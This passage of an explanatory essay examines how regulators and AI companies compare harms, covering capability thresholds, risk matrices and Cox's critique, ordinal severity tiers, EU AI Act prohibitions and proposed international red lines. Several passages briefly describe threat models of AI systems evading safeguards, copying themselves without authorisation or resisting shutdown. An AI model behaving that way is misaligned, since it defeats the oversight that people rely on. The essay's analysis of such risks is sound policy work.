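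The scores measure whether a policy contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good or the company keeps it. A careful company with a short policy could therefore score badly. Three of the assessors, Campos, Murray and Papadatos, also helped write the risk-management framework behind the criteria, so the criteria favour policies built on the same principles. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's newer document. The scores matter more now that some of these policies have legal force. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework.

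### Separate experts, one budget

With separate thresholds, biologists can decide what counts as dangerous help with a virus, and security researchers can do the same for hacking, without having to agree on how much money a death is worth. The evidence is also easier to challenge. If OpenAI had denied that Astra could attack well-protected systems, outside experts with access to the model could have tested the claim. Nobody could run a similar test of a claim that Astra added exactly $3 billion a year in expected damage.

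But the company still has one safety budget. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model use it covers. The Critical threshold requires stronger cyber safeguards, but it doesn't show whether the same computing would prevent more harm if used for biological safeguards or manipulation testing. With separate thresholds, the company can choose between these uses without giving a reason.

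Thresholds also turn gradual changes into steps. OpenAI released its first High cyber model in February 2026 and warned in August that Astra might be Critical. Models in between could improve enormously and stay in the High category. OpenAI still strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch, and it sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out. Both are sensible ways to soften the steps. But a hard step has the advantage that a company can't easily argue for slightly weaker safeguards each time it wants to release a model.

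### Harms off the list and near misses

Capability thresholds don't cover harms for which no threshold has been set. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These conditions keep the list manageable, but they favour sudden disasters that are easy to test for. A slow loss of trust in elections could fail the conditions on measurement and speed even if it eventually did great damage. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked abilities in 2025 and now deals with it through other policies.

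*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of that revision, objects that it also dropped the "unknown unknowns" category, which was meant to prepare for dangers nobody had identified yet. OpenAI now adds dangers after someone identifies them. Other companies have the same gap, and most of the twelve scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Listing a danger isn't enough either, since OpenAI lists manipulation but leaves its tier empty.

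Companies consider some combinations of abilities. OpenAI notes that a model good at both hacking and working alone for long periods could get around the safeguards against every other risk. It therefore requires safeguards against the model's misbehaviour before it uses a model rated High for cyber capability on a large scale inside the company. Anthropic gives automated AI research its own threshold partly because faster progress could bring all the other dangers sooner.

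Abilities that fall just short of a threshold are easier to miss. Suppose a model is slightly below the High level in hacking but very persuasive. Criminals could use it to trick an employee into revealing a password and then to move through the company's network, so it might do more damage than a less persuasive model just above the High level. Small risks that each stay below their own threshold can also add up. A company could catch some of these cases without an exchange rate by requiring a full review whenever a model comes close to two or more thresholds. It would also need to test for abilities, such as persuasion, that have no threshold of their own.

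## What can ordered severity tiers tell a regulator?

Severity tiers are ordered categories of harm or risk, such as "low", "moderate" and "high". They give a regulator a little more information than a capability threshold, which only separates models above it from models below it. A regulator can use tiers even for harms that have no unit of measurement.

*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) adapts a five-tier severity scale from Britain's National Health Service. An injury belongs in the lowest tier if it needs little or no treatment, in the middle tier if it adds 4 to 15 days to a hospital stay, and in the top tier if it leads to death. A regulator can sort injuries into these tiers without deciding how many long hospital stays are as bad as one death.

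### From tiers to a matrix

A severity tier leaves out how likely the harm is. A risk matrix adds this by pairing each severity tier with a likelihood tier and rating each pair.

| | Minor harm | Serious harm | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Low | Medium | High |
| Possible | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Low |

Militaries, hospitals and governments use such tables, and Raman and colleagues recommend a similar pairing of likelihood and severity for AI.

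The designer of the matrix has to choose how many tiers to have, where each one starts and what to call it. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) describes how these choices affect the result. For example, people tend to avoid the ends of a scale, so a designer may add an extra tier at the top that hardly anyone will use. Tiers can cover equal ranges, such as 0–20 and 20–40, or ranges that grow tenfold from one tier to the next. Many designers then number the tiers so that they can do arithmetic with them, which causes most of the problems.

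### The relabelling test

Suppose a regulator sorts AI incidents into three tiers. System A has had ten incidents, all in tier 2. System B has also had ten, with six in tier 1 and four in tier 3.

| Numbers for the three tiers | Mean for A | Mean for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1, 2, 10 | 2 | 4.6 |

Both sets of numbers keep the tiers in the right order, but A looks worse with the first and B looks much worse with the second. The ranking by total also reverses, because each total is ten times the mean.

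The median passes the test, because it is tier 2 for A and tier 1 for B whatever numbers the regulator assigns to the tiers. But it doesn't reflect how severe B's four worst incidents were, and those may matter most.

Some comparisons of whole records also hold under any set of numbers that increases with severity. Suppose System C has had five incidents in tier 2 and five in tier 3. For each tier, C has had at least as many incidents as A in that tier or higher, and it has had more in the top tier. C is therefore worse than A whichever increasing numbers are used, and it is worse than B for the same reason.

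Multiplying tier scores can also rank the smaller loss higher. In an example from Krisper, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every six months. On four-point scales, the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, for a product of 6. The plane scores 4 for impact and 1 for frequency, for a product of 4. Yet the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car only 26. (Krisper puts the car's total at about 100 litres, but half a litre a week comes to 26.) Renumbering the top impact tier from 4 to 10 would put the plane ahead, by 10 to 6.

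The numbers also affect people who never do the arithmetic. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people. The matrices were based on the UK's National Risk Register, in which each likelihood tier covers chances about five times as high as the one below. People understood the matrix better when the labels grew in the same way (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) than when they ran from 1 to 5. Those labels suit the likelihood tiers, which represent probabilities. The register's impact tiers are only ranked, so nobody could check whether each step up was five times as bad.

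### What Cox proved about risk matrices

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) is the best-known criticism of risk matrices. It compares their ratings with probability multiplied by severity, and finds that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). A matrix can also give the same rating to very different risks, and two people can reach opposite ratings of the same risk.

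Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the geometry behind these errors. On a graph of likelihood against severity, points with equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a likelier harm has to be less severe to carry the same risk. The cells of a matrix have horizontal and vertical edges, so the curves cut through them.

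Cox therefore set three modest conditions. Every risk rated "high" should be larger than every risk rated "low", a small change shouldn't move a risk straight from low to high, and equal risks at the two extremes should get equal ratings as far as possible. If likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 in equal steps, the matrix shown above is the only three-by-three matrix with three ratings that meets these conditions.

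Even that matrix is very coarse. Its low risks go up to about 0.33 and its high risks start at about 0.44, but its medium risks range from 0.11 to 0.67. A medium risk can therefore be larger than a high one or smaller than a low one. The ratings are certain to put two hazards in the right order only when one is rated high and the other low. If hazards were spread evenly over the matrix, about 12% of pairs would meet that condition.

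The matrix also rates an unlikely catastrophe as low risk. It has to, because the "unlikely" row includes probabilities close to zero. But the row also includes a 30% chance, and an AI regulator would hardly want to treat a 30% chance of catastrophe as low risk. The regulator could split the row into narrower bands or decide that catastrophes need attention at any likelihood.

### When a coin toss does better

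One of Cox's results concerns risks whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. Suppose a regulator rates the yearly risk of three AI-assisted crimes. It counts a chance above 50% or a loss above $500 million as "high". It rates a crime medium if it is high on only one measure and low if it is high on neither.

| Crime | Yearly chance | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 65% | $100 million | Medium | $65 million |
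| Data theft | 45% | $300 million | Low | $135 million |
| Attack on a payment network | 15% | $600 million | Medium | $90 million |

The crime with the lowest rating has the largest expected loss. These figures follow the kind of relationship Cox used, in which the chance equals a constant (here 0.75) minus the loss in billions of dollars. For crimes that fit this relationship, every medium risk has an expected loss below $125 million and every low risk has an expected loss above $125 million. A regulator who used the matrix to rank pairs of medium and low risks would get every pair wrong, whereas tossing a coin would get half of them right.

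Likelihood and severity are often related in this way, partly because people work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. Vatanpour and colleagues looked for the problem in Canadian data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81, but the matrix still ranked the medium risks above the low ones. It misranked risks only after the researchers added hypothetical cases that fitted the trend in the data.

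The researchers concluded that the danger was real but limited in practice, and that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. Their test is fairly weak support for matrices, however, because they assigned each infection a severity from 10 to 100,000 by judgement, so the "true" risks depended on numbers they had chosen. Even with those numbers, the largest risk in the low category was about a thousand times the smallest.

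### Better matrices

Some of these errors come from poor design. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, recommends logarithmic scales, on which each tier's range is a fixed multiple of the one below. Suppose every likelihood tier and every severity tier spans a factor of ten. Adding a risk's two tier numbers then ranks it roughly as multiplying its probability by its severity would. Two risks with the same total can still differ by a factor of almost 100. Risks whose totals differ by one may be ranked in the wrong order, but those whose totals differ by two or more are ranked correctly.

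This method combines the likelihood and severity of one risk. It doesn't add up several risks, since two harms in severity tier 3 don't make a harm in tier 6. It also needs a quantity that grows tenfold from one tier to the next, such as deaths or dollars, so it wouldn't work for damage to democracy.

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) describes a warning system for heavy rain in Sydney with tiers for moderate, severe and extreme rainfall. A 10% chance of moderate rain is enough for a yellow warning. Suppose one forecast gives a 9% chance of each tier, and another gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of anything worse. If the forecaster checks each tier separately, the second forecast triggers a warning and the first doesn't, even though the first is more threatening.

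Taggart and Wilke therefore define the tiers as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". The first forecast now has a 27% chance of moderate rain or worse and gets at least a yellow warning. The forecaster gives a probability for each tier and issues the highest warning that any of them triggers. A change in the forecast to likelier or heavier rain can never lower the warning.

An AI regulator could copy this by asking a developer to estimate the chance of at least 10 deaths, of at least 1,000 and of at least 100,000. The answers would be three points on an F-N curve. For harms that have no unit of measurement, the regulator could describe the tiers in words, provided that each tier clearly included everything worse. But it would have very few catastrophes to check the estimates against, whereas a weather service can compare its forecasts with the rain that falls.

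### The AI Act's three levels

The EU AI Act sorts systems into unacceptable, high and minimal risk without using a matrix. Many summaries add a fourth level, "limited risk", but Gasiola and colleagues leave it out because legal scholars have argued that it isn't a separate level.

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it belongs to a product that EU safety law already covers, or because its use is on a list in the Act. The European Commission can add a use to the list if it poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. This test requires only a ranking, so the Commission doesn't have to say how much greater the risk is.

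The levels don't rank systems by harm alone. For example, the Act bans AI that infers employees' emotions at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues think that the intrusion is just as excessive in the permitted cases, but that the better purpose moves the system from banned to high risk. A regulator therefore can't assume that a banned system does more harm than a permitted one.

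Gasiola and colleagues consider three ways to combine probability with severity, which they treat as ordinal.

Expected risk is probability multiplied by severity, but severity tiers that only give an order can't be multiplied. Expected risk might also make a possible disaster look like a minor problem. A one-in-a-million chance of €1 billion of harm has an expected loss of €1,000, less than the €5,000 expected from an even chance of €10,000 of harm.

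A balancing analysis also considers the benefits of the system's purpose, how far regulation would reduce the risk, and what regulation would cost companies and officials. The regulator then chooses the lightest level of regulation that leaves an acceptable balance. This approach fits the exception for medical uses, but someone still has to weigh rights against costs.

The third way is to assess severity and probability one after the other. A severity-first regulator sets aside systems below a severity cut-off and estimates probability only for the rest. Suppose one system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of sending an innocent person to prison, and another is almost certain to give thousands of people poor film recommendations. A severity-first regulator would examine the first system and ignore the second. A regulator that started with probability could do the reverse.

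Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a severity-first approach combined with balancing. Its high-risk list covers uses with severe effects, and a low probability of harm matters mainly as a reason to move a system to a lower tier afterwards. Against this reading, some of the Act's bans apply only if harm is reasonably likely, and its definition of risk gives priority to neither probability nor severity. A severity-first approach is still attractive for a regulator without a common loss scale, because it needs only a severity ranking and a cut-off. It also lets the regulator examine unlikely catastrophes instead of rating them low.

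The main weakness of ordered severity tiers is that they can miss small harms that happen often. A single social media post might affect a user's mood only slightly, but thousands of posts could damage her health. The regulator would have to judge the severity of the accumulated harm rather than of each post.

### Risk hacking

Companies want their systems in a lower level. Under the Act, a company can take a listed system out of the high-risk level if it judges that the system poses no significant risk, which gives companies an opening for risk hacking.

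A company can make a system look safer by collecting very little data. Suppose it tries the system on 30 people and sees no serious harm. If it uses the observed rate as the probability of harm, the estimated risk is zero, however severe the harm would be. But at 95% confidence, the result is consistent with harm to almost 10% of users. After 300 trials without harm, the upper limit would be about 1%.

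A regulator could remove the temptation to choose a convenient estimate by using the upper limit of the estimated risk. A company with less evidence would then have a higher risk to explain, which would be hard on small companies that can't afford large trials. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would at least make a convenient choice easier to spot.

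### AI Harmonics and the limits of a ranking

AI Harmonics, the index that Vei and colleagues based on a ranking of nine groups that AI harms, is an attempt to use only what ordinal data allow. They point out that renumbering the top group from 9 to 10 would leave the scores unchanged. This is true, but only because the index discards whatever numbers it receives and puts the ranks from 1 to 9 in their place. Its formula works out as

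$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{average rank} - 0.5}{9}$$

An average of ranks fails the relabelling test. Suppose one kind of harm falls half on artists, who rank 1, and half on the general public, who rank 9. Its average rank is 5 and its score is 0.50. A second kind falls entirely on users, who rank 6, and scores 0.61. If harm to the general public were so much worse that it deserved a 20, the averages would be 10.5 and 6, and the first kind would have the higher average.

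The researchers' checks don't address this. When they deleted 80% of the annotations at random, the kinds of harm at the top and bottom stayed the same, which shows that the result doesn't depend on a few incidents. Their scores also agreed closely with an older measure, the Criticality Index, but they prove that each measure is a linear function of the other, so the two had to agree.

The largest differences may still hold for any spacing. Political harm fell mostly on the groups near the top of the ranking, while financial harm was spread fairly evenly over all nine. The small gap between physical harm (0.73) and societal harm (0.70) could easily depend on the spacing. The method would reflect its data more accurately if it reported only the comparisons that hold for every spacing and left the other pairs unranked.

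### Queues, triggers and budgets

Severity tiers are good enough for deciding which AI systems to inspect first. A regulator with 200 systems to inspect could start with those in the top tier. It would put some systems in the wrong order, but the inspections would reveal many of these mistakes.

Tiers also work for escalation, in which a higher tier triggers stronger duties. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, which concerns food safety, advises giving each level of a matrix a clear meaning, preferably a quantitative one. For AI, "high" could mean that an outside auditor must examine the system before release. Companies would then know what "high" required, even if nobody could say how much worse it was than "moderate".

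Cox warns that the categories in a risk matrix can't show how to spend money effectively on reducing risk. The National Risk Register has likelihood tiers of 1–5% and 5–25%. Suppose one safeguard cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 4.8% to 1.2%, and another, at the same cost, cuts the chance of an equally severe attack from 5.1% to 4.9%. The first prevents 18 times as much expected harm but leaves its attack in the same tier. The second moves its attack down a tier, so a regulator that rewarded companies for lower ratings would favour the less effective safeguard.

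Tier ratings also can't be added into a total. An international standard on risk assessment, quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues, warns that no particular number of low risks equals a medium one. A regulator could still require a full review after three moderate ratings, as it might after near misses on several capability thresholds, without claiming that the three ratings equal one high risk.

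## When do fixed red lines work without measurement?

Under severity tiers, a regulator must still judge how much worse one harm is than another. Regulators can avoid that comparison with a red line, which prohibits a practice regardless of its measured harms and benefits. For example, the EU prohibits employers from using AI to infer their staff's emotions, even if an employer could show that the system increased profits by more than any court would award the staff in damages.

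### Rules and standards

A driver can obey a 50 km/h speed limit by checking the speedometer, but to obey an instruction to "drive safely" she must judge the road, the weather and the traffic. Lawyers call the speed limit a rule and the instruction a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by whether lawmakers decide what the law requires before people act or a court decides afterwards.

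Rules usually cost more to create than standards because lawmakers have to work out in advance what to forbid, but standards cost more to use because each person has to predict what a court would decide. Suppose a detailed rule about AI at work would cost officials €5 million to write and each company €2,000 in legal advice, while a standard that prohibits "unreasonable" intrusion would cost €200,000 to write and each company €50,000 in advice. The rule is cheaper overall if more than 100 companies need advice. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey the law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

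Fixed rules forbid some safe acts and permit some dangerous ones. A speed limit can stop a driver from doing 55 on an empty road but allow her to do 48 in thick fog. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate question from whether its content is set before or after people act. Lawmakers could set different limits in advance for fog and for empty roads, but drivers would find the longer rule harder to follow.

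A red line is an especially strict rule. Lawmakers still have to judge that a practice is nearly always too harmful to allow, but they do this once, so an inspector doesn't have to repeat the judgement for every company.

### The original prohibitions in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act originally prohibited eight practices. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The table shows four of them.

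| Prohibited practice | What the line covers | What an inspector would need to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Building facial-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately | A use | Where the images came from |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | A use | What the system infers, and whether it has a medical or safety purpose |
| Manipulating people in a way that causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | A use and its outcome | How the system changed people's behaviour, and how much harm followed or was likely |
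| Live facial recognition by police in public places | A use | Whether the police had a permitted purpose |

The other four cover exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting crimes from profiling alone, and inferring traits such as religion from biometric data.

An inspector with access to a company's records could show, without measuring any harm, that it had scraped faces. The manipulation ban, by contrast, depends on harm. So does the ban on exploiting vulnerable people, which, according to Gasiola and colleagues, requires someone to assess how probable significant harm is. The Bundesnetzagentur's guide also says that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. The consequence of breaching such prohibitions is fixed, but deciding whether they apply can be as difficult as applying a standard.

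### The ban on sexual deepfakes

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers AI systems that generate realistic sexual or intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

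The new bans treat the company that sells a system differently from the person who uses it. A user breaks the law only by using the system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so accidental output doesn't count. A seller breaks it if the system is intended to make such material, or if the system lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly makes such material without significant modification. The law doesn't prohibit the general ability to generate images.

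A regulator can test a system by asking it for prohibited images, but it first has to find the system. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that 50 members, including about one in six of the women, were depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Only eight of these members, all women, had manipulated sexual images of them online at the time. Another 22 had pages about them that linked to tools for making such images. Some of the other search results may never have led to an image.

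Shultz and colleagues published their audit in October, before the bans took effect, so it can't show whether they work, but it does show why enforcement will be difficult. EU rules rely heavily on victims to find and report the images, and most of the harm is on small sites that are often based outside the EU. Even when the offence is clearly defined, officials can't enforce the bans against an operator they can't find or make pay.

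Money also becomes relevant again when a regulator punishes a breach. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. An app maker with €1 million of turnover could therefore be fined at most €70,000 under the Act, though criminal law may also apply. An operator that expected to avoid detection might treat the fine as a cost of doing business.

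### Proposed international lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, urges governments to agree on international prohibitions by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes. It defines red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. The campaign gives examples but doesn't endorse any particular line.

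| Example | What the line covers | How a breach might come to light |
|---|---|---|
| Giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons | A use | Inspection of secret military systems |
| AI that deceives people into thinking it is human | A behaviour | Tests and users' complaints |
| AI that can copy itself without authorisation | A capability | Tests in a sealed environment |
| AI that people can't shut down after losing control | A capability | Shutdown drills, which could miss rare failures |
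| Manipulating large populations with more than human persuasive skill | A capability and a use | Comparison with human experts, plus evidence of a campaign |

The campaign groups the examples into uses and behaviours, but several of the behaviours are capabilities. A company can breach a ban on a capability before its model has harmed anyone, so a regulator can act earlier. But such a ban also prohibits models that their owners would have used safely.

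Some examples of red lines also need a lot of measurement. One would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI that finds and exploits software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. To apply it, a regulator would have to compare the speed of attack with the speed of repair, both of which vary from one program to another, and decide what counts as "uncontrolled". This red line is closer to the capability thresholds in company policies than to a ban on scraping facial images.

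Governments could make a capability ban easier to apply by setting the threshold well below the dangerous level of capability. Raman and colleagues recommend margins of safety for such thresholds, and cite a commitment by AI companies that it should be possible to tell whether a threshold has been breached. Suppose a model needs to complete ten steps to copy itself onto other computers. A ban on models that can complete seven would allow for tests that underestimate what a model can do, but it would also ban some models that could not complete the last three.

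For verification, the campaign suggests an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It also cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which countries destroyed all of their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of weapons. That total excludes any undeclared weapons. Inspectors can weigh a chemical, but an AI model is a file that someone can copy to another country in hours.

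Governments have already agreed on some red lines. In 2024, the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2021, all 193 UNESCO members adopted a nonbinding recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. By July 2026, the campaign had reported workshops and diplomatic meetings but no new treaty on red lines.

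Major powers seem to fear many of the same things. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, lists cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. But the measures it describes are mostly pre-release testing and incident reporting. Two governments that fear AI-made pathogens can still disagree about which models to prohibit.

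### How small a chance should a red line allow?

A law that allowed no chance of a breach would forbid almost everything, including nearly every general image generator, because no safeguard is perfect. Suppose an image generator makes 100 million pictures a year, and its safeguards let through one prohibited picture in every 10 million. It would make about ten prohibited pictures a year.

Under the EU's new bans, safeguards are acceptable if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material. The law sets no figure for "sufficiently", and any figure would depend on whether it covered a single picture or a year's output.

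In 2006, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith described a deeper problem with tolerated chances. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. He probably means to kill them, but he might not know about the danger, in which case he is innocent. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person might still allow the shot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 1%.

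Now imagine two skiers above two different groups of people, each with a 0.6% chance of being innocent. Each shot passes the 1% limit. But if the chances are independent, the chance that at least one skier is innocent is

$$1 - (1 - 0.006)^2 \approx 1.2\%$$

Shooting either one is allowed, but shooting both therefore exceeds the limit. An AI company would face the same puzzle if it had two models that each carried a 0.6% chance of helping terrorists make a biological weapon. It could release either model, but releasing both would break the rule.

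Judging each act separately is simple, but it puts no limit on the combined risk. A company that made 200 independent releases, each with a 0.6% chance of a breach, would have a 70% chance of at least one breach. It could also split a release that failed the limit into several smaller ones that passed.

A company could instead apply the limit to everything it does. If each release carries a 0.1% chance of a breach, the first ten use up nearly all of a 1% allowance. The eleventh exceeds it, even though it is no more dangerous than the first, because all the releases share one allowance. The company could recover some of the allowance by withdrawing an old model, even one that had done no harm, because the limit applies to the chance of a future breach. A regulator would still have to choose the period and decide whether several companies share one allowance.

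A third possibility is to limit the risk to each potential victim. If the two acts endanger different people, nobody faces more than a 0.6% chance of harm, so both acts can go ahead. This is attractive for harms such as sexual deepfakes, where each victim has a separate complaint. But exposing a million people to a 0.6% chance each would produce about 6,000 victims without exceeding anyone's individual limit. This approach also fails for an epidemic, because two dangerous models could threaten the same people.

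The law can avoid much of the problem by banning conduct based on its purpose rather than its chance of causing harm. People can be sure they are obeying a ban on deliberately making child abuse images, however many other images they make. The EU takes this approach for users, but it can't do so for companies whose general-purpose systems might make such images by mistake, so their duty depends on "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. For accidents and misuse by others, a shared allowance seems the best answer, though it requires the probability estimates that a red line was supposed to avoid.

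### When two red lines conflict

A company can obey any number of bans on its own actions by doing nothing. For example, it can obey bans on building self-copying models and models that can't be shut down by building neither. Rules conflict when one requires action, or when an earlier mistake has left only bad options.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* mentions two versions of a shutdown rule. Its own example prohibits developing AI that people can't shut down after losing control. The other, from the 2018 Universal Guidelines for AI, requires people to shut down any system once they can no longer ensure meaningful control. If engineers lost control of an AI controller that a hospital's power supply depended on, the duty to shut it down could conflict with a rule against cutting off power to patients. A ban on building such a system would have prevented the conflict, but it wouldn't help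 the engineers once the system was running.

Lawmakers could rank the two rules in advance. If protecting patients always came first, engineers would know to keep the controller running. But they might then leave a dangerous system on for days to avoid a tiny risk to one patient. A more sensible ranking would depend on how dangerous each option was, which would again require comparing the harms.

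A ban can also hinder its own enforcement, because testers may have to ask a system for child abuse images to find out whether it will make them. The EU exempts legitimate testing of this kind, as well as the work of authorities investigating crimes. This exception is fairly easy to apply because it depends on who is acting and why, not on whether the test prevents more harm than it causes.

### Exceptions that require weighing

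*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) separates the absolute prohibitions in Article 5 from the relative ones, which allow exceptions. The ban on live facial recognition by police is relative. The Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, lets police use the technology to prevent an imminent threat to someone's life or a terrorist attack, to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, and to find suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

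The four-year condition is a bright line inside an exception. An officer can look up the maximum sentence without judging how harmful the crime was. But Article 5 also requires the authorities to consider the seriousness, probability and scale of the harm of not using the system, and weigh it against the effects on everyone's rights. To find one suspected kidnapper, they might have to scan the faces of 100,000 people at a railway station. Someone has to decide whether finding the suspect justifies the loss of privacy, with no common unit for comparing the two.

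The consent exception in the deepfake ban can be applied without such a comparison. If an actor has explicitly agreed to a nude scene made with AI, the company doesn't have to show that the film is valuable enough to justify it. Lawmakers weighed the competing interests when they wrote the exception. Emergencies are harder to settle in advance, because refusing any exception could mean that someone dies whom almost everyone would want to save.

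### Bargaining, evasion and lesser harms

A fixed line can make it easier to refuse a good offer, because customers have no price to bargain over. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of War restricted the use of its AI for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the company refused to lift these limits in early 2026. If Anthropic had been willing to weigh surveillance against revenue, the department could have tried a higher offer.

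Fixed legal rules have a similar advantage for a regulator. If a safeguard is required only when its cost is reasonable, a company can exaggerate the cost, and the regulator may not know enough to object. A company gains nothing by exaggerating the cost under an unconditional ban. Companies still have a reason to lobby while lawmakers write the ban, and a company can reinterpret a red line it set for itself. The campaign cites OpenAI's promise to halt development above a critical level of cyber capability as a red line already in use. But when OpenAI first suspected that its Astra model had reached that level, it paused only part of the work.

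Companies can also try to relabel their products. The AI Act doesn't count fatigue or pain as an emotion, so a company that sells "stress detection" to employers might rename it "fatigue detection". The Act has good reason to make this distinction, since detecting a tired lorry driver can save lives. But an inspector would have to examine what the system infers instead of relying on its label.

Red lines are also slow to change. The AI Act had no specific ban on nudification when it entered into force in August 2024, and one took effect only 28 months later. A broad standard against degrading uses of AI could have covered the practice from the start, but companies would have had less warning of what it prohibited.

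The new ban also leaves out images that fall just short of it. For example, it doesn't cover a realistic picture of a classmate in underwear that shows no intimate parts or sexual activity, even if a student sends it to the whole school without her consent. Other laws may apply, but the red line doesn't help a regulator decide how seriously to treat the case.

Fixed red lines also don't help much with choosing which breach to pursue. A regulator with enough staff for one investigation might have to choose between an employer that reads the emotions of 50,000 workers and an app that has made sexual deepfakes of 20 people. Article 5 prohibits both, so the regulator must decide for itself which is worse.
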